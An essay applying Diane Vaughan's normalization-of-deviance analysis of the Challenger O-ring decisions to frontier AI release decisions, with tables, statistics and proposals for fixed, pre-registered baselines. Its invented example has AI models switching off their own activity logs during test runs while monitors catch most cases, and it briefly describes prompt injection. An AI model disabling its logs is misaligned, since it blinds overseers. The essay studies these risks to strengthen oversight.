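# Normalization of deviance in repeated AI model release decisions

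## How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings before Challenger

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2015), her study of NASA and the Space Shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

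A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of Challenger's booster rockets. NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas was burning such seals in flight. After each flight, engineers examined the damage, managers reviewed it, and the Shuttle flew again. Companies make a similar series of decisions when they release one artificial intelligence (AI) model after another. Each model has some known faults, and the company decides whether to release it in light of the last release.

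### The joint and its two rubber rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built each booster's steel case in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, the rim of one segment slid into a U-shaped slot on the next. A related joint connected the case to the nozzle.

Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. Putty in front of them shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty toward the rings and compress the air in between, forcing the first ring, the primary, into the gap between the metal parts. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary failed.

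The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas even to touch the O-rings. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) notes that the design specifications did not permit erosion, the engineers' word for rubber burned away. The baseline against which reviewers should have judged each flight was therefore zero erosion.

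Engineers had doubts about the joint before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol used water to pressurize a case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint's metal parts bent apart instead of closing up as engineers had predicted, and the gap at the primary ring widened by as much as 0.052 inches. This "joint rotation" could also pull the secondary ring off its seat. Thiokol did not think it would cause significant problems, but in January 1979 engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable".

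NASA kept the design, and in November 1980 it classified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle but which had a backup. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall removed the backup from that classification because the secondary O-ring could not be relied on once the joint had rotated. NASA's rules required a backup for this kind of part, so a headquarters official signed a waiver, a recorded exception to a requirement, on 28 March 1983. The next Shuttle launched a week later. Several managers told the Presidential Commission that they had still considered the secondary ring a working backup in all but the worst cases, and later decisions to accept damage relied heavily on that belief.

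### The damage, flight by flight

In an appendix to its report the Presidential Commission set the damage found after each flight beside the charts that managers showed at the following reviews. The table lists every flight with measurable erosion of a primary ring. (NASA changed its way of numbering missions in 1984.)

| Flight and launch date | Deepest erosion of a primary ring, in inches | What the next reviews made of it |
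|---|---|---|
| STS-2, 12 Nov 1981 | 0.053 (field joint) | No discussion |
| 41-B, 3 Feb 1984 | 0.040 (field), 0.039 (nozzle) | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-C, 6 Apr 1984 | 0.034 (nozzle) | No mention at the top review |
| 41-D, 30 Aug 1984 | 0.028 (field), 0.046 (nozzle) | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, 24 Jan 1985 | 0.038 (field) | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, 12 Apr 1985 | 0.068 (nozzle) | No mention at any review |
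| 51-B, 29 Apr 1985 | 0.171 (nozzle) | Problem "closed" |
| 51-G, 17 Jun 1985 | 0.023 (nozzle) | No mention at any review |
| 51-I, 27 Aug 1985 | 0.064 (nozzle) | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, 30 Oct 1985 | 0.075 (nozzle) | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, 26 Nov 1985 | 0.039 (nozzle) | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, 12 Jan 1986 | 0.004 (field), 0.011 (nozzle) | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

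The O-ring erosion did not get steadily deeper from flight to flight. Challenger's fatal leak came through a field joint, and the deepest erosion measured in a field joint before then was still from the second Shuttle flight. But the reviewers' response to erosion did change. They said nothing about it in 1982, gave a worked-out justification in 1984, and used a stock phrase in late 1985.

The justification for accepting erosion dates from the weeks after flight 41-B. Thiokol had concluded that small holes in the putty let a jet of hot gas through to the ring, and calculated that the jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held three times the motor's pressure. The margin between the two depths was about 5 percent. On 8 March 1984 the word "acceptable" appeared beside "erosion" on a review chart for the first time,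 and at the end of the month officials at the top review agreed to fly.

NASA headquarters asked for a formal study of the seals but treated the request as separate from the flight reviews, so no launch had to wait for the answer. Thiokol and Marshall responded on 19 August 1985, nine flights after the request.

Meanwhile, one of NASA's precautions was adding to the damage. Technicians checked that the rings were in place by pumping air into the space between them. NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch because the putty might hold the pressure itself and hide a bad ring. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, which let more jets of hot gas reach the rings. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Presidential Commission that they had understood this. They preferred some erosion to a ring that might not be seated at all.

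Flight 51-C, in January 1985, brought a different kind of damage. It was the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints before they sealed, which engineers call blow-by. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said the gas had turned the grease between the rings black "just like coal". Thiokol told Marshall in February that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could show the same thing. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

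Thiokol then tested how fast a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100 degrees, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that the secondary ring had only a slight chance of sealing once a third of a second had passed after ignition.

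The worst O-ring damage before the accident occurred on 51-B, which flew in April 1985. Thiokol did not open the nozzle joint until 25 June. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint", a formal status for unresolved problems, on the Shuttle and then waived it for each later flight.

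Mulloy explained that the nozzle had passed its air test at only 100 pounds, so the putty could have hidden a badly seated ring, and that testing at 200 pounds would prevent a repeat. On 2 July he presented the problem to the top review as closed. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Presidential Commission, later told him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint should at least have been suspect. Mulloy replied that the field joints already had the stronger air test. His explanation may well have been right about the one ring, but it also meant that a result far outside the prediction was not treated as evidence against the prediction.

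Some engineers were frightened by then. Boisjoly wrote to his vice president on 31 July that a similar failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, but its members soon complained of delays, and one manager opened his October report with "HELP!" Yet the August briefing to headquarters, which covered the whole history of the damage, concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

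In December Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in Marshall's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 staff at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake. As a result of it, no open constraint came up when managers reviewed the next flight, Challenger's.

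On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol engineers argued against launching in the cold forecast for the morning, and managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission put the joint temperature at launch at 31 degrees, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

### Vaughan's five-step cycle

Vaughan went into the archives expecting to find misconduct. The Commission's report, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". What she found, by her account, was managers and engineers who followed NASA's procedures and mostly agreed with each other. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, reports that the same sequence of five steps recurred launch after launch. The flight of 41-B and the decision to launch 41-C show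 it most clearly:

1. A signal of potential danger appears. Workers took apart the boosters from 41-B and found charred O-rings.
2. The organization officially acknowledges the danger. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a record in its tracking system.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They compared the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches with the laboratory result of 0.095.
4. The organization officially accepts the risk. The top review agreed to fly, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
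5. The Shuttle launches. 41-C left the pad on 6 April 1984 and came home safely.

The last step supplied evidence for the next round. According to Vaughan, the first acceptance set a numerical standard, and the successful flight after it turned that standard into a precedent. For example, when the top review considered the blow-by from 51-C in February 1985, the chart justified the risk by "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review for 41-C, eleven months earlier. The redundancy was the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982.

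By the autumn of 1985 managers judged new damage by whether it lay within "experience", rather than against the design or even the calculated maximum, and experience now included a primary ring that had never sealed. The baseline had drifted over a series of decisions, without new evidence that the looser standard was safe. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the first acceptance the critical one. One manager told her that after the first accepted anomaly "You can't go back." Each later decision looked small and correct to the people making it, and they saw where the series was heading only in hindsight.

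The record does not always follow the cycle. NASA did not formally acknowledge the STS-2 damage when it happened, and no flight review covered the erosion on 51-D and 51-G. In those cases NASA kept flying without deciding to accept the damage, because nobody had raised it with the people who would have had to make that decision.

### Why the damage did not alarm insiders

A burned seal that an outsider would see as a clear warning was one of many at NASA, because the Shuttle was a new design and came back from every mission with something damaged. Before the first flight, NASA had written a procedure called "The Acceptable Risk Process" for deciding which remaining risks it could live with. Vaughan found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the charts for other Shuttle parts too. Engineers who used the phrase were following the rules, and by then it caused little alarm.

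The order in which the damage appeared also mattered. Vaughan sorts the signals into mixed, weak and routine. A signal was mixed when engineers found damage, corrected what they took to be the cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and then saw several flights without damage. For instance, after the erosion and first blow-by on 41-D, the next two missions came back with undamaged rings.

The cold-weather O-ring damage on 51-C was a weak signal. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of about 20°F. Such cold is extraordinary in Florida, and the engineers did not expect to see it again. They also had no proof that it had caused the damage, since other things had damaged rings on warmer days. Boisjoly told Diane Vaughan that there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

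The damage then became routine. Seven of the nine flights from April 1985 to January 1986 came back with eroded rings. Vaughan argues that this reassured the engineers. They had chosen the stronger air test knowing that it would cause erosion, so erosion seemed to confirm that they understood the joint. This account of their thinking is convincing for most of the flights, but it fits 51-B poorly. The damage on that flight was nearly double the predicted maximum, and Mulloy told the Commission that it was something "we certainly did not understand".

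### Production pressure and the Flight Readiness Review

The pattern of decisions, the first of three layers in Vaughan's explanation, describes how the standard moved. The second layer, which she calls the culture of production, helps explain why a capable agency let it keep moving for four years. During the Apollo moon programme, Congress had paid for nearly everything NASA asked for. To get funding for the Shuttle, however, NASA sold it to Congress as a kind of bus service that would largely pay for itself, which required frequent launches. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the vehicle "operational", which implied that testing was over.

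This production pressure seldom involved orders to ignore danger. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, points out that NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. The O-ring problem was ambiguous, and the vehicle seemed to be tolerating it. To delay the schedule over it, an engineer needed numbers showing that flight was unsafe, but once NASA had declared the Shuttle operational, there was little opportunity to run the tests that might have produced them. The pressure also affected which problems NASA treated as serious. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank was an expensive loss, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

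NASA's Flight Readiness Review should have caught this. Every launch went through four levels of review: the contractors, the project offices at centres such as Marshall, the Shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and finally headquarters, usually about ten days before launch. Marshall alone could hold up to five briefings on the boosters. The reviews were adversarial and open to all, and NASA's manual required that reviewers get enough information for "an independent judgment regarding flight readiness".

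In practice, the upper tiers had little information to judge by. Thiokol and the booster office produced the data, the analysis and the recommendation, and each tier worked from what the tier below had passed up. Vaughan describes thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the bottom, reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. For example, an 18-page briefing at Marshall in February 1985 linked the blow-by damage on 51-C to low temperature. Nine days later, the material for headquarters fitted on a chart or two and no longer mentioned temperature.

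The reporting rules made matters worse. Project staff followed up only anomalies outside the record of earlier flights, so once reviewers had accepted a kind of damage, staff didn't follow it up when it recurred. The Presidential Commission found that this practice let major problems drop out of the reporting system.

The flight rate was a further difficulty. The top review for 51-G took place on 11 June 1985, two weeks before anyone saw the damage to 51-B's worst O-ring. NASA launched 51-G on 17 June, and had begun the lower-level reviews for the next flight, while that ring was still unexamined inside its nozzle.

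Vaughan calls the third layer structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, without anyone deliberately concealing it. At NASA, the safety staff relied on the agency's own programmes for money and authority and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was independent, but it visited rarely and heard mainly about problems the engineers already considered serious.

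However, her claim that everyone at the agency knew about the damage is overstated. The August 1985 briefing gave headquarters the full history, but Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Presidential Commission that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the seal had no dependable backup. The upper two levels also apparently never learned that Marshall had imposed a launch constraint. The top reviewers lacked some of the facts as well as an understanding of how bad the problem was.

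### Release decisions in AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what any developer has achieved. The best known are large language models, which write text and code and can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before letting outsiders use a frontier model, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving its users. The developer then makes a release decision, choosing whether to make the model available to outside users or to widen the access some already have.

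Developers publish two kinds of document relevant to that decision. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards those capabilities call for. It is roughly comparable to the booster's design specification. A system card is a report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. It is closer to the charts at a Flight Readiness Review.

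The leading AI companies now release new models several times a year. For comparison, NASA flew nine Shuttle missions in 1985, its busiest year before the Challenger accident.

Vaughan's steps apply fairly easily to such a series. The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer's safety framework requires that a model never switch off the log of its own activity during 1,000 test runs. The first model never does. The second does it in 4 runs, which is the signal of danger, and the safety team acknowledges it in a written report. Engineers review the evidence and find that a separate monitor caught all four cases. They estimate that the monitor could handle 10 cases per 1,000 runs. The release committee then records an exception that accepts up to 10 cases per 1,000 runs while the monitor is running. The developer releases the model, and no customer reports any harm.

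The third model switches off its log in 9 runs. The draft system card calls this within the accepted range, and the committee discusses it for a few minutes. The fourth model switches off its log in 14 runs, and the monitor misses two of them. Engineers trace the misses to a wrong setting, correct it and raise their estimate of how many such runs the monitor can handle to 20. The repair fixes the cause of those two misses, and the committee agrees to release the model. When the fifth model comes up for review, the chart shows 20, although the framework still requires zero.

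## Telling drift apart from learning, rule-breaking and deliberate risk-taking

In the invented example above, a developer began by tolerating no cases of a model switching off its log and ended by tolerating 20 in every 1,000 runs. The standard may have drifted, but engineers might instead have found that the original limit was needlessly strict, a manager might have ignored it, or the company might have decided that an early release was worth the risk. The right remedy depends on the cause. The threat of punishment may deter someone who knowingly breaks a rule, but it does little to stop people who believe they are following one.

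The table lists five explanations for a loosened standard and the records each tends to leave. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term.

| Explanation | What happened | Records to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | People accepted small departures one at a time, each time believing the result was safe | Approvals that cite earlier approvals; "no harm so far" as the main evidence; an original requirement that nobody formally changed |
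| Knowing rule violation | Someone knew that a requirement applied and went ahead without permission | A requirement in force with no exception on file; altered or missing reports |
| Deliberate cost-benefit choice | Decision-makers saw a danger and judged the gain to be worth it | Memos or minutes that weigh money, time or market position against expected harm |
| Groupthink | Members of a close-knit group kept quiet about their doubts to preserve agreement | Quick unanimity; few alternatives discussed; private notes or later testimony about unspoken doubts |
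| Justified revision | New evidence showed that the old standard was stricter than its purpose required | Tests finished before the decision; an argument that addresses the original reason for the standard |

### The dispute over Challenger

Even for Challenger, the best-documented case, people who have studied the same records disagree about which explanation is right. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed managers as well as the joint. It found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice against launching, contrary to the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The top two Shuttle officials, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

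Many people took this to mean that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. Scholars call such a manager an "amoral calculator", someone who weighs the gains from a violation against the likely penalty. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, rejects that account of Challenger. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her account of testing it. She compared the three most controversial alleged violations with NASA's procedures and found that all three were within the rules. Members of the Commission, for instance, had thought NASA was recklessly setting aside requirements when it issued waivers, but the waiver was a formal procedure. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

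Vaughan also cites cases in which there was evidence of deliberate calculation. Ford executives compared in writing the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank, with a monetary value for the lives the redesign would save. Executives who fixed prices for heavy electrical equipment later said they had known it was illegal. Such evidence is uncommon. When the criminologist Peter Grabosky analysed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, he found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. However, the lack of a memo at NASA is weak evidence that no one there knowingly traded safety for money, because people who do that have good reason not to write it down.

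Groupthink is a poor explanation for the night before the launch, since Thiokol's engineers argued openly against flying. But after Thiokol's managers changed the company's position, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan attributes the silences that night to rank and specialization. Some people deferred to authority, while others felt they had not worked on the boosters recently enough to comment. Thiokol had also switched off its microphone for its private discussion, so the NASA participants did not know that its engineers still objected.

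Critics think Vaughan excuses the managers. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Allinson (1998) argues that the word "mistake" hides the accountability of the people who made the decision, and that obeying procedure is no excuse when lives are at stake. He adds that nobody can prove a launch is certain to fail, so the burden of proof should have stayed with those who wanted to fly. Vaughan's own book reports that top officials purposefully weakened NASA's internal safety system, and Allinson asks how that can count as a routine error.

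Participants were harsh as well. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. The philosopher Daniel Little, drawing on McDonald's memoir, reports in *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) that NASA was considering a second supplier for the boosters and had delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. During the private discussion, a senior executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Little concludes that executives at both organizations put production and business ahead of safety.

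Roger Boisjoly had argued against the launch that night. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012), senior managers told the engineers they had not proved their case. In his account, Boisjoly calls the decision "irresponsible" and hopes to reduce "unethical decision-making practices" in industry and government. Vaughan's book states that neither he nor McDonald accused anyone of knowingly violating safety rules to meet the schedule. That may be accurate, but "unethical" is a much stronger charge than "mistake".

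Her claim that nobody broke the rules is also open to question. Aldrich told the Presidential Commission that headquarters and Marshall had reviewed the O-ring problem in the summer of 1985 without going through his office. He thought this was "against the documented reporting channels".

Vaughan's explanation is most convincing for the approvals of 1984 and 1985, when managers and engineers mostly agreed and each decision built on an earlier one. It is less convincing for the final night, because by then the managers had heard a specific warning from the people who knew the joint best, and Thiokol had a strong commercial reason to please NASA. Drift helps explain why the managers asked for proof of danger, since they had been accepting damaged rings for two years, but it does not fully explain why Thiokol's executives overruled their own engineers. The cuts to NASA's safety staff look like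 a deliberate choice to save money. An investigator should therefore classify each decision separately rather than apply one label to the whole history. Classifying a decision as drift also does not settle who was at fault.

### Applying the concept to AI developers

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that conditions at frontier AI companies resemble those that preceded Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They name four mechanisms:

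- **Production pressure.** Companies compete to release first, so people who urge caution have to justify a delay.
- **False assurance from prior success.** A model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, and the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information, so a concern may never reach the person who decides.
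- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Developers write the safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results themselves.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly after a disaster, so the cases cannot show how often the same conditions end safely.

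They propose a way to tell learning from drift. Policy revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if its standards are drifting. Researchers could code each revision as stricter or looser and place it on a timeline with competitive events and safety incidents. Barkett and colleagues would add the testimony of former staff to the same timeline. That would help, although people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of those who work on it.

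The test is a good start, but timing alone will often mislead, because a rival's release can carry safety information. The rival may publish a new attack that also works on the developer's model, or a better way to measure a dangerous ability. If the rival's model already gives the public some dangerous ability, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. In any of these cases, a revision made a week later could be a reasonable response to evidence.

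Rivals also release models so often that coincidences are likely. Suppose a developer's rivals make 20 notable releases a year at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the 14 days before any given date is 1 − e^(−20 × 14/365), or about 54 percent. If the developer revised its safety framework six times for reasons unrelated to its rivals, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that at least five of the revisions came within two weeks after a rival's release. With so few revisions per company, a researcher would need a very strong pattern, or records of why the company acted, before drawing a conclusion.

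A more serious problem is that the test would probably have missed the drift at NASA. When NASA first formally accepted erosion, it was responding to new safety information (the damage on flight 41-B) and had test results to support the decision. The direction of the change should have raised suspicion, because bad news led to a looser standard.

A company can also cite real evidence for a change that it wanted anyway. Its motive does not make the evidence false. But a company that wants a certain answer may run several analyses and publish the one that suits it, or begin looking for evidence only when a limit is about to block a release. Four further questions make the test harder to fool:

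1. Did the evidence point toward a looser standard, or did the company loosen the standard after bad news?
2. When did the work behind the revision begin, and did the company already have a model that would fail the old limit?
3. Has evidence of similar quality ever led the company to tighten a standard?
4. Which other analyses did the company run, and what did they find?

Outsiders can sometimes answer the first and third from published documents. The second and fourth usually require access to internal records.

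### How far the evidence from other industries goes

Barkett and colleagues overstate what a review of 33 studies can show when they cite it as having found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it covered. For that review, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four databases for papers that used the phrase "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", and kept those on safety in high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, aviation and rail. One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into themes, including production pressure, culture and a lack of negative consequences.

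Because the search selected papers that already used the concept, it could not show how often drift occurs or how often it leads to an accident. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, since most were conceptual. By their count, 21 relied on secondary data, and seven of the others were case studies. They call their own model of how the themes interact "preliminary and untested". The review does show that specialists in many industries have found the idea useful and tend to name similar causes, although there are differences between industries. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but the gradual acceptance of risk appeared in only three, compared with eight of the nine papers on the process industries.

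Sedlar and colleagues describe a study in which Robin Dillon and colleagues counted the anomalies that NASA reported on each Shuttle mission. The number fell over time before the loss of Challenger, and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003. A falling count could mean that engineers were fixing faults, which would be learning, or that they had stopped reporting them. Testimony shows that O-ring erosion was going unreported. Aldrich told the Presidential Commission that he had gone back through the anomaly reports and found no entries for erosion, because the booster project did not class it as an anomaly. An AI developer's reports of misbehaviour likewise need to be checked against the raw logs.

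### Hindsight and missing norms

After a disaster, investigators know which signals mattered and can look for them. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* (2024), a paper on drift in healthcare, calls it a "seemingly universal truth" that early warnings turn up after major accidents. Similar warnings would presumably turn up at many organizations that had no accident, if anyone looked. Aerossurance notes Vaughan's view that hindsight narrowed the Presidential Commission's attention.

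The Challenger launch decision shows that hindsight can mislead, but also that blaming hindsight can be a poor excuse. After the accident, two investigators plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all the launches and found a clear link with cold. According to Vaughan, nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made that chart before the launch. Thiokol's own charts included gas leakage on a launch at 75 degrees, which seemed to undercut its argument about cold. It would be unfair to judge the managers as if they had seen the later chart. But as Little points out, the engineers' concern was specific, based on data, and at least a year old by the night of the launch. It is therefore sensible to base any such judgement only on documents written before the outcome.

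Investigators should also find out how common a practice was before calling it a deviation. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* recommends this for hospitals, where a shortcut that precedes an injury may be how staff work every day. A study of AI releases would need to examine those that were not followed by an incident as well as those that were, and count the standards a company tightened as well as those it relaxed.

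It seems possible for people to notice drift before an accident, because both the baseline and any evidence for changing it already exist. Someone at NASA could have compared the design specification with the review charts in the autumn of 1985. Barkett and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they suggest that drift is invisible to the people undergoing it until disaster exposes it.

Another objection is that a young industry has no settled norm to deviate from. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators built up their standards over decades, often after accidents. Barkett and colleagues write that AI has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline. A developer that tests too little then doesn't look deviant if every other developer does the same.

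The objection has some force, but the Shuttle was also a new kind of vehicle, and NASA still had a baseline for its O-rings in the design specification. A developer that publishes a safety framework also sets itself a standard, and outsiders can hold it to that standard even if no one else in the industry agrees with it. If a company never made a commitment, or made one too vague to break, critics have little basis for accusing it of drift. They can still argue that its practices are unsafe, but they need evidence about the danger rather than about the company's history.

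The security researcher Johann Rehberger uses the term to describe people supervising AI products less closely once they are in use. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his warning that vendors are coming to trust the output of language models although it remains unreliable. Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page. Companies let a model take consequential actions, nothing goes wrong, and they gradually stop having a person check. He argues that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", which resembles NASA's reasoning. However, a developer could hold its release standard steady while its customers grew careless, or the reverse.

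### Three hard cases

The following cases are invented, and each is harder to classify than it first appears.

**A threshold raised after better tests.** A developer's framework calls for extra safeguards if a model completes more than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the company's estimate of the point at which a model could help a novice break into a business network. Staff later run a trial in which novices attack a realistic network, and find that models scoring up to 40 percent give them no measurable help. The company raises the threshold to 40 percent.

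This is probably learning, because the company will tolerate the same amount of danger as before and only the measurement has improved. Thiokol also had real test results in 1984, but they showed how much erosion a ring could survive, when the design permitted none. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared this to a bridge, in a passage that Allinson quotes. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, and the uncracked part is not a safety margin. The verdict would change if the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. It would also be less certain if the company began the trial only after its next model had scored 35 percent. In that case, someone with no stake in the release should repeat the trial.

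**A threshold raised after a rival's launch.** A rival releases a model that scores 45 percent on the same tasks. Ten days later, the developer raises its threshold from 20 to 45 percent, explaining that the ability is now publicly available and that nobody has reported harm.

If attackers can get equivalent help from the rival's model, holding back a second one may protect few people. The developer would have to show that they can, since the rival's safeguards may block most such requests. It should also restore the old threshold if the rival withdraws the model or strengthens those safeguards. Ten days without reported harm is almost no evidence of safety, because a break-in can take far longer to discover. Without the analysis, the change is either drift or a commercial choice, and it might be possible to tell which from the meeting minutes. It is drift if managers sincerely believed that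 the rival's experience had shown the higher threshold to be safe, and a deliberate trade if they discussed losing customers and accepted the extra danger. The rival may later cite the developer's new threshold to justify raising its own, and both companies will then have loosened their standards without learning anything about the danger.

**An openly announced trade-off.** A developer states that its new model fails a requirement in its framework, and that it will release the model anyway because waiting would leave the market to less careful companies. It describes the danger, names the executive who decided, and says the exception expires in six months.

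This is a deliberate cost-benefit choice rather than drift, because the company knows it is departing from its standard and says so. If the framework gives the executive no power to grant exceptions, the choice also breaks the rules, even if it is public. The announcement at least lets other people challenge the reasoning. Allinson objects that NASA never told Challenger's crew about the O-ring problem, so they could not decide whether to accept the risk. An announcement addresses only part of that objection, because a model can harm people who never chose to use it. The choice would become drift if, six months later, the company renewed the exception mainly because nothing had gone wrong, or if the report on the next model compared it with this one and left out the original requirement.

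## Judging a release against a fixed standard instead of the last release

Suppose a developer lets some failure rate, such as how often a model gives dangerous help when asked, rise by up to 10 percent with each release. If every release uses the whole allowance, ten releases multiply the rate by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If the original model gave such help in 10 of every 1,000 test conversations, its tenth successor would give it in about 26, even though no single release added more than 2.4 cases per 1,000.

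Chance variation makes the steps even harder to see. With 1,000 test conversations per model, nobody can reliably tell a true rate of 10 per 1,000 from a true rate of 11. The developer would need about 130,000 conversations for each model to catch a rise that small four times out of five, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

A rule that a new model must not be "significantly worse" than the last one can be looser than it sounds. If the old model failed in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, a new one could fail in 18 and still pass a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Using fewer conversations would make passing even easier. But 1,000 conversations are plenty for a comparison with the original rate. A model with a true failure rate of 10 per 1,000 would fail 26 or more times in fewer than one in 50,000 such tests.

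### Writing the baseline before testing

A baseline needs more than a number, because people can loosen a standard without changing the number. Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, traced how this happened with turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have started with a rule from civil aviation. Before it certified an engine for a given running time, two sample engines had to run twice that long without failure, and a cracked blade counted as a failure.

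Engineers then found cracks in many blades of one fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. The answer to the objection that the factor of two had disappeared was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900, which was above the new limit. But two other samples that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack found at 1,375 seconds could also have formed much earlier, since the last inspection that found no cracks was at 1,100 seconds.

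Finally, NASA argued that a blade had failed only if it broke completely. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He conceded that inspecting the blades and replacing cracked ones might be safe, but the evidence that cracks always grew slowly enough came from three engines.

A developer can guard against this by writing down the definition of failure, the test and the counting rules, along with the limit, before anyone sees the new model's results. The table lists all four for the invented developer whose models switched off their own activity logs.

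| Part of the baseline | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model stops, edits or deletes its activity log, for any reason |
| Test | 3,000 runs of long computer tasks, using the release version and the tools customers will have |
| Limit | No failures |
| Counting | Every run counts once it has started; the test team explains in writing any run it discards |
| Consequence | No release until engineers have fixed the cause and the model has passed 3,000 new runs |

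The last row matters because engineers who fix one fault and rerun only the failed cases learn nothing about other faults. Someone outside the release team should keep a dated copy.

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to do part of this. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". For each major danger, signatories normally set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also allow a safety margin, for example in case their tests missed some of what the model can do. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, offers sample wording that any company may copy for such a framework.

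### Recording departures and changing the baseline

An exception should state the original requirement in its original words, the result, the evidence that the release is safe anyway, who approved the exception and when it expires. Every later review chart should show the original requirement beside the accepted figure. For the fifth model in the invented example, the entry would read "20 accepted, 0 required".

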